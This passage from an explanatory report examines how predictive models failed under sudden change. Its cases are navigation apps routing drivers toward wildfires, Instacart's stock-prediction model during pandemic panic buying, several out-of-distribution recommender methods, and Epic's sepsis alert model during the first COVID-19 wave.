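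Garcia (2019), in *Los Angeles City Hall wants mobile apps to help ease traffic*, reports that apps also sent drivers to the wrong places during the 2019 Getty and Palisades fires, and that the city was still looking for a way to work with the companies. Koretz is again the main source, but he describes cars entering Bel Air, so it isn't clear whether he was talking about these fires or the one in 2017.

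By the January 2025 fires, Google was showing more information about the danger. Secret Los Angeles reported that Google was working with local authorities on road closures, and that a search for the Palisades Fire would show a map of its approximate boundary and major road closures. Google's *How Watch Duty is using Gemini to get wildfire alerts out faster* (2026) says the company's search results also featured Watch Duty, a nonprofit wildfire alert app, alongside official guidance. This would have helped people who looked up the fire, but neither account describes which roads Google Maps recommended, so they don't show whether its routes had become safer.

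Google has also helped Watch Duty detect fires sooner by building a tool that transcribes emergency radio. In July 2026, the tool flagged the first dispatch to a fire in Washington State in under 30 seconds, and volunteers then verified the fire and sent an alert. Similar technology could shorten the delay before a road closure reaches an app, although this tool alerts people and does not change their routes.

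### A closed highway in British Columbia

The problem recurred during the Bald Range wildfire in British Columbia, which surged towards Okanagan Lake on the night of 7 August 2026. The fire forced some 20,000 people to leave and destroyed about 150 structures, according to The Canadian Press' *Charred road to recovery as crews work to restore services* (2026). Search-and-rescue officials warned that Google Maps and Apple Maps were diverting drivers from the closed Highway 97 onto an unpaved forest road that could lead them into the fire, according to IBTimes UK's *Don't Trust Your Sat-Nav* (2026). They told people to rely on DriveBC, the province's road information service.

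The apps seem to have had data on the highway closure, since they were sending drivers around it. If so, the closure feed worked for the highway and left the forest road as the next-fastest route. A hard constraint against closed roads protects drivers only from roads on the closure list, and officials are likely to close a highway before they get to every forest track. The fire covered about 15 km in a few hours, so a list that was an hour out of date could have missed several kilometres of threatened road. As in Los Angeles, the report doesn't give the number of misdirected drivers.

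### Whether evacuees should use the apps

Navigation apps can also help people evacuate from a fire. In *Developing Transportation Response Strategies for Wildfire Evacuations*, Zhao and Wong (2021) simulated a fire in the hills of Berkeley, California, using survey data from people who had evacuated from real fires. In the simulation, limiting households to one car and having more drivers (for example, half of them) follow live traffic routing reduced the number of vehicles caught in the fire front by more than 50% and evacuation times by about 30%. Zhao and Wong recommend that public agencies partner with routing services.

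This is consistent with what happened in 2017. The simulated drivers were leaving a danger zone, so a less crowded exit was often a better one. Many of the drivers who complained about Waze were trying to get past a closed freeway, and the less crowded streets led them towards the fire.

A much smaller share of people used navigation in real evacuations than the 50% in the simulation. Wong and colleagues surveyed people affected by three California wildfires or groups of fires, including 226 from the December 2017 fires in Southern California. Between 8% and 19%, depending on the fire, used GPS navigation to choose their route. The survey might have missed commuters who were only passing through, so it is weak evidence of how many people the apps misdirected around the Skirball Fire.

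An app designed for evacuations could also account for where a fire is heading. *EscapeWildFire* (2021) presents a prototype that displays a modelled fire and guides people away from it, either with turn-by-turn directions or by showing which way to go. The paper describes other work on guiding people out of wildfires in real time as very limited. Such an app could warn drivers to avoid a road before officials close it, but its directions would depend on a fire forecast, which could fail in an unusually severe fire.

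## Grocery and shopping recommendations in March 2020

When the pandemic disrupted shopping in March 2020, the grocery delivery service Instacart could measure how often its model was wrong because its workers reported which items they failed to find, whereas nobody counted how often navigation apps sent drivers towards the Los Angeles fires. Instacart's engineers noticed the problem, retrained the model on newer data and had recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy by June. The harm was mild, mostly missing groceries and annoyed customers, but the case shows that repairing a model during a disaster requires a record of its mistakes and newer data to retrain it on.

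### How Instacart predicts what is on the shelf

Instacart's customers order from local shops through an app, and workers called shoppers collect the items. The app can't simply look up what is in stock, because Instacart covers more than 80,000 shops with separate inventory systems and nobody reserves an item before the shopper picks it up, as the company explains in a later blog post, *How Instacart's Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic*. Instacart therefore uses a machine-learning model to estimate the probability that a shopper will find a given item in a given shop. It trains the model on shoppers' reports, which mark each item as "found" or "not found".

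If the estimated probability is below a threshold, the app doesn't offer the item. If the probability is above the threshold but still low, the app offers the item and suggests that the customer choose a possible replacement.

A low threshold gives customers a wide selection but leads to more missing items, while a high one hides products that are on the shelf. Instacart calls this the trade-off between selection and found rate, the share of ordered items that shoppers find.

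### From 93% to 61%

*How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that, from mid-March, a measure of how many items Instacart's shoppers found fell from 93% to 61%, which alerted the company's engineers. If the measure is the share of ordered items found, a 20-item order would have gone from missing one or two items to missing about eight.

The article isn't entirely clear about what the measure was, because it also describes the measure as how often the model's predictions were correct. That can differ from the found rate, which falls if customers order more of the products that are hardest to find, even if the model's estimate for each product is as good as before.

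The main cause was concept shift, a change in the relationship between past records and current stock. Normally, if shoppers had found toilet paper in a shop for weeks, it was safe to predict that the next shopper would find it too. After customers began to stockpile toilet paper, wipes, hand sanitiser and staples such as eggs and cheese, finding an item last week was no longer good evidence that the same shop had it today. The evidence for concept shift is stronger here than in the Los Angeles fires because Instacart had outcomes from before and after the change.

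Instacart also mentions supply problems and labour shortages, which made stock levels change quickly. The company took on hundreds of thousands of new shoppers at the same time. Some may have marked items as missing because they didn't know where to look, so part of the fall could reflect inexperience instead of empty shelves. Neither source separates these effects.

Instacart found the problem because it kept comparing predictions with new outcomes, and those outcomes were available as soon as a shopper reached the shelf. A test on held-out data from February would not have revealed it. As Vanian notes, a model can work well on its old data and still be inaccurate once conditions change.

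Vanian reports that customers got annoyed when the app offered an item that never arrived, and Instacart adds that the share of orders cancelled because items were out of stock rose sharply. These harms are far less serious than being told to stay in a flood zone. A missing delivery could be more serious for someone who was isolating and needed baby formula, but neither Vanian nor Instacart reports such a case.

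### Ten days of data instead of several weeks

Instacart cut the model's training data from several weeks' worth to "up to ten days". Sharath Rao, the company's machine learning director, told Vanian that Instacart had to trade the volume of data against its freshness.

An invented example shows why a shorter period helps. Suppose shoppers used to find toilet paper in a shop 95% of the time, and after a sudden change they find it 40% of the time. A very simple model predicts the average found rate over its training period:

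| Days since the change | Prediction from 28 days of data | Prediction from 10 days of data | Actual found rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 68% | 40% |
| 10 | 75% | 40% | 40% |
| 28 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The model with the shorter period becomes accurate after ten days, while the other takes four weeks. A real model uses more inputs than an average does and may adapt faster, but old records bias it in the same way.

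The drawback is that ten days contain fewer records. If shoppers look for the product twice a day, ten days give 20 records and 28 days give 56. The typical random error of an estimated rate p from n records is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

When p is 40%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points for 20 records and 6.5 for 56. If someone orders a spice once a fortnight, a ten-day period may contain no records of it, so the model has to rely on similar products or shops. The surge in orders in March 2020 probably reduced this problem, since each day produced more records than usual.

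Recent data also go out of date quickly. In the week before Vanian's article of 9 June, protests over the killing of George Floyd affected when shops opened, how well they were stocked and what people bought. A model trained on ten calm days in late May would have missed this. Conversely, a model trained only on days of panic buying could keep predicting empty shelves after shops have restocked. If the app hides those products, fewer shoppers look for them, so the model gets few new reports that would correct it.

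Instacart also began updating its predictions every hour instead of every three, so that the app would stop offering an item sooner after it sold out. The company adjusted the settings that control how the model learns, too. By June the measure had returned to about 85%.

The new model's contribution to this recovery is unknown. Shops also had almost three months to restock, which would have made items easier to find even with the old model. Instacart could have separated the two effects by keeping the old model running in the background and scoring both models on the same orders, but neither source mentions such a comparison.

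Retraining also works only if the new conditions last long enough to collect and use new data. Instacart had months during the pandemic, but Google's earthquake system had seconds, and the county in the invented hurricane example had two days. Even at Instacart, the first customers to order after the change got predictions based on the old conditions.

### Changing the threshold without retraining

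Instacart says its models adapt slowly to abrupt changes because they need many observations. Until they adapt, the old threshold does not give the best balance between selection and found rate. In its later redesign, the company added thresholds that it can change faster, without retraining the model, and set separate values for different retailers, locations and product categories.

Suppose the app offers any item with a predicted probability of at least 60% of being in stock. During a rush on groceries, the model predicts 70% for toilet paper and 75% for light bulbs, but shoppers find toilet paper 30% of the time and light bulbs 75% of the time. Raising the threshold to 80% for everything would hide both items. Raising it only for paper products would hide toilet paper and keep light bulbs, even though the model's prediction for toilet paper would still be wrong.

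This fallback is useful because detecting that paper products are running out takes much less data than retraining a model of the whole shop. But a person or an automatic rule still has to detect which category has changed and set the new threshold.

Instacart also began to tell customers more about the uncertainty by adding "low stock" and "many in stock" badges, and a "Request" button for items that were running low. Unlike a threshold applied to everyone, a badge lets each customer decide whether to take the risk. The company reports a significant decrease in baskets containing hard-to-find items and an increase in orders, but gives no figures.

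The company tunes this balance for customer retention. It found that customers whose orders arrived complete were twice as likely to order again as those with a low found rate. Retention is a reasonable goal for a shop, but it may not suit every product in an emergency. A parent might want to see baby formula that has a 20% chance of being in stock, even if most such orders go unfilled.

The problem continued after the redesign. Instacart says that smaller crises, including floods in New York and shortages of baby formula and tampons, also caused spikes in orders cancelled because items were out of stock. It presents adjustable thresholds as a way to respond to such events but does not report how well they worked.

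### A causal model of changing customers

Researchers in out-of-distribution recommendation have been developing systems that cope better with changed conditions. Most of these systems predict which items people will choose, whereas Instacart's model predicts whether a shop has them. The two problems are related, since panic buying changed both what people chose and what shops had in stock. None of the five papers discussed here tests its method on a disaster, although one uses the pandemic as its opening example.

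In *Causal Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (2022), Wang, Lin and colleagues start from the problem that old purchases can mislead a recommender after a customer's circumstances change. For example, someone who used to buy cheap shoes gets a much better-paid job, but the system keeps recommending cheap shoes. Retraining would eventually fix this, but they point out that the recommendations stay bad until the system has collected enough new purchases. Instacart had the same problem in March 2020.

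The paper's method, COR, divides a customer's preferences into those that depend on recorded features, such as income, and those that depend only on hidden traits, such as a wish to own what everyone else owns. It then estimates

P(D | do(E₁ = e₁′), E₂),

where D is what the customer will choose, E₁ the recorded features, e₁′ their new values and E₂ the hidden traits. The "do" means that the method treats the change in income as something imposed from outside, and works out its consequences. It does this in three steps:

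1. It estimates the hidden traits from the whole purchase history, and uses them to work out the preferences that don't depend on income.
2. It estimates the hidden traits again as if the purchase history were empty, and combines them with the new income to work out preferences about things like price.
3. It puts the two sets of preferences together and ranks the items.

The old purchases therefore still count towards the customer's taste in general, but no longer towards how much the customer will pay.

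Wang and colleagues tested COR on three changes: a large rise in simulated customers' incomes, the difference between weekday and weekend spending on the Chinese food platform Meituan, and moves to another state by users of the review site Yelp. They measured recall, the share of the items a person went on to choose that appear near the top of the list. For the simulated customers, COR's recall in the top 20 was 14.4%, compared with 10.7% for the best rival. Its recall in the top 50 was 14.2% on Yelp, compared with 9.6% for the best rival, and 3.7% on Meituan, compared with 2.4%.

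These are clear gains, but COR did not remove the effect of the change. In the simulation, its recall was 36.3% for customers whose incomes had not risen and 14.4% for those whose incomes had. The second step, which ignores old purchases, helped much less on real data than in the simulation. Without it, recall fell from 14.4% to 7.6% in the simulation but only from 14.2% to 13.8% on Yelp.

COR would probably not have helped much on the first day of panic buying. It requires information about which recorded feature has changed, and most customers had the same age, address and income as the week before. Their shopping changed because they feared the virus and empty shops, and the paper leaves such unrecorded changes to future work. A "pandemic" feature wouldn't have solved this, because its value would have been "no" in every earlier record, so the model could not have learned how a "yes" affects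 purchases.

COR might have been more useful a few days later, once some purchases from the new conditions were available. It keeps the preferences that shouldn't have changed and updates only the others. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it outperformed rival methods when there were few new purchases, and its advantage shrank as more came in. A company with only a few days of new data would be short of new purchases too, but nobody has tested COR on a change as broad as the one in March 2020.

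### Looking for hidden conditions

Other methods try to infer the unrecorded condition. *Graph Representation Learning via Causal Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (Zhao, Lan and colleagues, 2024) uses the pandemic to explain why this is needed. People bought masks during lockdowns, and many also bought fitness equipment and electronics because they were stuck at home. In the paper's hypothetical failure, a recommender learns from these purchases that people who buy masks want exercise bikes, and keeps recommending bikes to them after the lockdowns end.

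Their method, CausalDiffRec, tries to separate such temporary links from lasting preferences. It estimates

P(Y | do(G)) = average of P(Y | G, e, I) over the conditions e in the training data,

where Y is what a user will choose, G is the record of who chose what, and I stands for stable attributes such as an item's category. If mask buyers want exercise bikes under lockdown but not otherwise, averaging over both conditions weakens the link.

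The method is limited because the formula averages only over conditions in the training data. In the mask example, the pandemic has already happened and the system has to cope with the return to normal. Instacart had the reverse problem in March 2020, when its data covered normal life and the pandemic was new. CausalDiffRec creates extra conditions by adding and removing links in the purchase record, but nothing ensures that any of them resembles panic buying.

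The experiments on CausalDiffRec test three kinds of change, none of which involves a pandemic. The test for changes in popularity uses data in which all items are about equally popular. The test for changes over time uses each user's most recent choices, and the test for changes in exposure uses data from users who were shown nearly every video instead of those an app had picked. The test of recent choices is the closest to Instacart's situation. On that test, CausalDiffRec's recall in the top 20 was 4.6%, compared with 4.4% for the next-best method.

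A direct test would use shopping data from 2020. Researchers could train each method on orders up to February, score it on the second half of March, and compare it with a plain model retrained on the latest ten days.

*Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents CILER, a newer method that also infers a hidden condition. CILER improved all 12 ranking scores across three datasets when user features, time or place changed. But these changes were "within shared support", meaning the training and test data cover the same range of cases, even if some are much more common in one than in the other. The experiments don't test conditions that have no counterpart in the training data.

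### Adapting before the outcomes are known

A system can also adjust itself while people are using it, before anyone knows whether its recommendations were right. *Dual Test-time Training for Out-of-distribution Recommender System* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this called DT3OR. It takes a trained model and the latest data on users and items, sorts combinations of users and items into groups with similar tastes, and adjusts the model to make the groups more distinct.

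One part of the adjustment, sharpening, makes the model more certain about its groups. If qᵢ is the probability that a case belongs to group i, the new target is

pᵢ = qᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ qⱼ^(1/T),

where a smaller T gives a sharper result. With T = 0.5, probabilities of 60% and 40% become about 69% and 31%. The other part takes cases that the model is confident about, pulls members of the same group together and pushes the groups apart.

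This helps if the groups are right, but if they are wrong, it increases the model's confidence in a mistake. Yang and colleagues prove that the adjustment improves recommendations, but the proof assumes that a step that sharpens the groups also reduces recommendation error. Without outcome data, an operator can't check whether this assumption holds in a disaster.

The DT3OR experiments use COR's three datasets and two more, Amazon books and Steam games, in which behaviour changes from weekdays to weekends. None of these changes resembles a disaster. Adding DT3OR to COR raised recall only slightly, from 14.4% to 14.8% in the simulation and from 14.2% to 14.4% on Yelp.

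The method would have had another weakness for Instacart. A surge in orders for toilet paper shows that people want it, but not whether any is left, which the company learned from its shoppers' reports. Those reports arrived quickly, so Instacart had little reason to adapt without them. Adapting without outcomes is more attractive when they take weeks to arrive, but the delay also makes it harder to notice that the adjustment has made things worse.

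### Preparing for the worst case near the training data

Distributionally robust optimisation tries to prepare a model before conditions change. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, or error, over the training data. The robust version minimises the worst average loss over all distributions that are close to the training data:

min over θ of max over Q of E_Q[L(f_θ(x), y)], where D(Q, P) ≤ ρ.

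Here f_θ is the model with settings θ, and L is its loss when it predicts the outcome y from the input x. P is the distribution of the training data, Q is a possible future distribution, and E_Q is the average over Q. D measures how far Q is from P, and ρ is the greatest distance allowed. A larger ρ prepares the model for bigger changes but usually makes it perform somewhat worse on ordinary days.

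In many versions, each Q is the training data with different weights. Here is an invented example for a shop with 10,000 records:

| Condition | Training records | Average loss | Weight in ordinary training | Weight in robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weeks | 9,900 | 2 | 99% | 50% |
| Holiday weeks | 100 | 10 | 1% | 50% |
| Panic buying | 0 | unknown | 0% | 0% |

In ordinary training, the average loss is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 10 = 2.08, so better predictions in holiday weeks would barely lower it. With the robust weights, it is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, and most of that comes from the holidays. Each holiday record now counts 50 times as much, so training puts more emphasis on reducing holiday errors.

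Panic buying gets no weight because there are no records of it to weight. Setting its weight to 50% by hand wouldn't help, since there would be no outcomes from which to calculate a loss. The same problem arises with storms stronger than any on record.

The same limit appears in a common choice for the distance D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(Q, P) = Σ Q(x) log(Q(x) / P(x)).

If Q assigns panic buying a nonzero probability and P assigns it zero, the fraction has a zero denominator and the distance is infinite, so no finite ρ can include Q. *Distributionally Robust Graph Out-of-Distribution Recommendation via Diffusion Model* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about earlier robust recommenders.

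The paper's own method, DRGO, instead uses the Sinkhorn distance, which depends on how far the training records would have to move to turn P into Q. This distance stays finite even if P and Q don't overlap. In principle, training can therefore cover cases slightly beyond the data, such as an order for six packs of toilet paper when the largest on record was five. But the data contain no observed outcome for such an order. Whether a thousand of them would empty the shelf depends on the shop's deliveries, which the distance formula doesn't include.

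In practice, DRGO is also a form of reweighting. It sorts users into groups, with the best results at about five groups, and gives more weight to those on which the model does badly. Zhao and colleagues state that their guarantee can be tight only if the new distribution lies within the "convex hull" of the training groups, meaning that it is a mixture of them. A month of panic buying would not meet this condition, because it is not a mixture of ordinary and holiday weeks.

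The DRGO experiments cover the same three kinds of change as those for CausalDiffRec, so they don't include a disaster either. On Yelp data with a change in popularity, DRGO's recall in the top 20 was 1.7%, compared with 1.1% for the next-best method. DRGO's recall was 12% on Yelp data without the change.

Robust training can also give too much weight to bad data, because records with errors tend to have high losses. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a robust version of a standard recommender did worse than the ordinary version once more than 20% of the records were false. DRGO therefore cleans the data and discourages extreme weights. These steps make sense for random errors, but they could make recommendations worse at the start of a disaster, when the first orders for a dozen packs of toilet paper look much like mistakes.

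## Sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19

Unlike Instacart, hospitals could not quickly check whether their sepsis alerts were right when COVID-19 reached them in spring 2020. Nurses at the University of Michigan noticed that the alerts had become far too frequent, and the hospital paused them. The case is now a standard example of a medical model that failed in the pandemic. There is good evidence that the number of alerts rose sharply, but much less evidence that the model became less accurate.

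### How a score becomes an alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. Doctors usually treat it with fluids and antibiotics and try to start early. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research that links each hour of delay with a 4% increase in mortality. But the early signs, such as a fever and a fast pulse, are also common in other illnesses.

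Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, developed the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff about patients at risk. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that Epic built the first version from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about the patient (x) by a fixed weight (b), adds the results and turns the sum into a probability:

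p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ)).

The model recalculates the score every 15 minutes from facts that include vital signs, laboratory results and medication. Karandeep Singh, who headed the committee that oversees such models at Michigan, explains in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score, from 0 to 100, is the percentage chance of sepsis within six hours. Michigan's threshold for an alert was 6, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6.

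At two Houston hospitals described in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), a warning interrupts doctors and nurses when they open the chart of a patient whose sepsis score has reached 6. The warning flags the patient for a sepsis check but leaves treatment to the staff.

### Why COVID-19 could set off the alerts

In an invented example with three signs, b₀ is −4.6, so a patient with none of them has a score of 1. A fever adds 0.9 to the sum, a fast pulse 0.6 and fast breathing 0.8. A patient with all three has a sum of −2.3 and a score of 9, which sets off the alert.

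A patient with COVID-19 and the same three signs also scores 9. The weights come from records that end in 2015, before COVID-19. If many feverish patients now have a virus and no bacterial infection, a fever is weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis than it was, but its weight stays at 0.9. This is called concept shift. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, gives it as the reason Michigan stopped using the model.

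It is not always clear whether such an alert is wrong, because a virus can also cause sepsis and a patient with severe COVID-19 may meet the definition. If so, the alert correctly identifies the danger but could still prompt the wrong response. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that many hospitals designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections. Antibiotics are central to those procedures but do nothing against a virus.

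### Alerts at 24 hospitals

Wong, Cao and colleagues wanted to know whether the numbers supported the nurses' complaints. They collected the model's scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems, in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri, from 3 November 2019 to 25 April 2020. They applied a threshold of 6 everywhere, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and lined up the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case. These are the daily figures for all 24 together:

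| Weeks from first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 4 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 5 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% but the number of alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert more than doubled. It generally rose at the larger hospitals, while the change varied more at the smaller ones.

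Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Wong and colleagues found that the pause coincided with the rise in alerts there, so the nurses had noticed a real change, which was also happening at other hospitals.

### Whether more alerts meant more wrong ones

The study did not measure the model's accuracy, a limitation noted in the paper. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations to make room for COVID-19 patients, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Even if the model had worked exactly as before, it would have flagged a larger share of patients.

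The table helps to separate the two changes. In the first week after the first case, the share rose from 9% to 11% although the number of alerts hardly moved, so the rise came entirely from having fewer patients. If the only change between week −3 and week 3 had been that 3,525 patients who would never have set off an alert stayed at home, the 953 alerts would have come from 6,634 patients, a share of 14%. But having fewer patients can't add alerts, so the other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than those they replaced, or who had more of the signs that the model counts.

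Some of these patients probably did have sepsis, but a rise in sepsis alone would not explain the figures. At Michigan before the pandemic, the model flagged 33% of hospital stays with sepsis and 17% of those without it, and 7% of stays involved sepsis. If the rate of sepsis had doubled to 14% and nothing else had changed, the share of stays with an alert would have been

0.14 × 33% + 0.86 × 17% = 19%,

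compared with 18% before. The share hardly moves because the first version was only about twice as likely to flag a patient with sepsis as one without. These rates are for whole stays and the table's are for single days, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that the model had become more likely to flag patients of at least one kind, those with sepsis or those without.

Even that would not prove that COVID-19 had changed what a fever means. Patients recovering from a planned operation presumably set off few alerts, so when they stay away, the alert rate among the remaining patients without sepsis goes up. Precision could have risen or fallen. In the example above, it would have roughly doubled, from 12% to 24%, just because sepsis was more common. However, Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports on a study of more than 800,000 encounters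 at nine hospitals from January 2020 to June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with several illnesses, possibly because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick people.

Doctors could settle the question by reviewing a random sample of alerts from February and April 2020 without seeing the scores. An automatic count would be less reliable because researchers often identify sepsis from records partly by whether doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. If doctors gave antibiotics to COVID-19 patients as a precaution, some of those patients would count as sepsis cases, and the alerts would look more accurate than they were.

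Finlayson and colleagues were less cautious in their letter, which appeared four months before the 24-hospital study. They call the alerts "spurious" and attribute them to changes in patient demographics and in what a fever meant. They may well be right, and they had inside knowledge, since Singh co-wrote both the letter and the study. But the letter gives no accuracy figures, and the later study says only that such a shift "could have" caused the rise. The stronger claim has nevertheless spread. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a review on another subject, states as fact that the hospital had to turn the system off because it could not adapt to changing patient demographics.

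Epic declined to comment on the 24-hospital study, according to Healthcare IT News' *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows*.

### What an alert costs when staff are scarce

There was a case for pausing the alerts even if the model was as accurate as before, because every alert takes staff time. In the first wave, more than a quarter of patients in hospital with COVID-19 died or needed intensive care. Across the 24 hospitals, alerts rose from an average of about 40 a day per hospital to 57. If each takes ten minutes, the staff time needed at each hospital rose from about six and a half hours a day to nine and a half.

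Most of that time goes to patients who don't have sepsis. If 12% of the alerts were right both before and after, false alerts rose from about 840 to 1,200 a day across the 24 hospitals. Precision would have had to rise from 12% to 38% to keep the number of false alerts constant.

Staff who see many false alerts may also start to dismiss them without looking, a problem called alert fatigue. Nurses at Michigan told the hospital that the level of alerts felt "untenable", but the study did not measure whether they had begun to ignore alerts.

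When the alerts are turned off, some patients with sepsis lose a warning, though at Michigan this loss was probably small. Wong and Otles' team had tested the first version of the model there on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, before COVID-19. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and set off alerts in 18% of all stays. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* also reports that in 183 of the 6,971 stays with an alert, or about one in 38, the model flagged a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

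Epic disputed these findings. In Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company replies that a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one would spare ward doctors and nurses false alarms. In principle, Michigan could have raised its threshold in April 2020 to reduce the number of alerts instead of pausing them, but it would have had to choose the new threshold without knowing how accurate the scores were for COVID-19 patients. The two sides also define sepsis differently. A researcher quoted in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* calls Epic's definition, which relies on billing codes, imprecise.

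The Houston results, from 2023, fit Michigan's better than Epic's. Only 7.6% of the alerts came within six hours before sepsis began, and half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had begun. A hospital that paused such a system in a crisis would lose few useful warnings. The decision to pause would be much harder with a more accurate model.

### Nurses as the first detector

The nurses at Michigan could tell something was wrong without knowing which patients turned out to have sepsis, because they knew how many alerts they normally got and could compare an alert with the patient in front of them. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that all clinicians who use such models look for cases where the prediction and their own judgement disagree, and ask whether anything about their work has recently changed.

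The letter also says that a hospital committee that understands both the software and the wards should make it easy to report concerns, tell those who report them what happened next, and monitor the model. For new diseases and other unexpected events, the letter suggests switching the model off temporarily or retraining it, depending on the cause. Michigan already had such a committee, which may be why the complaints led to a decision within weeks.

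Staff reports may not reveal a drop in alerts, because nurses are less likely to notice missing alerts than ones that interrupt them. If COVID-19 had instead lowered the scores of patients with sepsis, the wards would have had fewer alerts and nobody would have complained. *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* describes a failure of this kind in Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza levels in the United States. The model completely missed the H1N1 pandemic because it relied too much on the usual seasonal pattern. An automatic alarm on the number of alerts could at least detect a sudden drop as well as a sudden rise.

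### The second version

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Hospitals can also tune it to their own patients' records. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, which may have contributed to its poor results. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert based on the order comes too late to help much.

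In the largest test so far, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, scored 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Their main measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Coin tossing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. To compare precision fairly, the team set each system's threshold so that the model found 60% of the sepsis cases:

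| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per sepsis case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The second version performed better than the first at every site. On the same patients, the first version had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a precision of 7% to 14%.

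A model can have a high AUC and low precision when the condition it predicts is rare, as sepsis is. Of 1,000 encounters at Michigan, about 41 involved sepsis, and the model flagged 25 of those. It also flagged 163 (17%) of the other 959, so only 25 of the 188 flagged encounters involved sepsis. The AUC doesn't depend on how common sepsis is, so it can stay the same while staff get many more false alerts. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* found that models predicting death after surgery had a drastically worse trade-off between precision and recall once the pandemic began. The AUC of some of them barely changed, so a hospital that tracked only the AUC could have missed the decline.

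The results may also somewhat overstate how well the alerts performed, because staff could see them. If an alert led a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient was more likely to count as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this but found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new version went live.

Two other tests avoided the problem by hiding the scores from staff. Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained copy on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in 2024. Its AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three definitions of sepsis. Under the definition used in training, one threshold gave 82% recall but only 11% precision.

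The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the version without local tuning on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. Scored once per stay, the model had an AUC of 0.86 and gave 6 false alerts for every true one. Scored every hour on whether sepsis began within the next eight hours, it had an AUC of 0.62 and gave 24 false alerts for every true one. Hourly scoring is closer to what a nurse experiences, since alerts arrive throughout a stay. Dutta and colleagues got an AUC of 0.84 for predictions over eight hours, and local training may explain part of the difference.

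Hospitals often limit the burden on staff by muting further alerts for a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this for the second version, and found that muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts. But when Tuttle's team simulated muting, the hourly AUC fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance. Early false alarms had muted later alerts that came closer to the start of sepsis. In an epidemic that sets off many false alarms, muting could therefore spare staff some alerts but hide more of the warnings they need.

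### Whether any test covers a new epidemic

None of these three tests covers the start of an epidemic. Their data run from August 2023 to March 2025, when hospitals were already familiar with COVID-19. Dutta's team found no decline in performance over its study period, but that period lasted less than six months and included no comparable shock.

The second version is probably better prepared for COVID-19 because it is trained on local data. The copy at Mass General Brigham was trained on about 250,000 encounters between January and May 2023, which would have included patients with the disease. That data has no examples of the next new disease, and collecting another five months of records would take far too long in an emergency. In 2020, the share of patients with alerts more than doubled within three weeks.

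Researchers could get closer to an answer by training the second version only on records from before 2020 and testing it on records from spring 2020, much as Sun's team withheld strong storms from a weather model. They would need reliable labels for which patients had sepsis, and should report precision and the number of alerts as well as the AUC.

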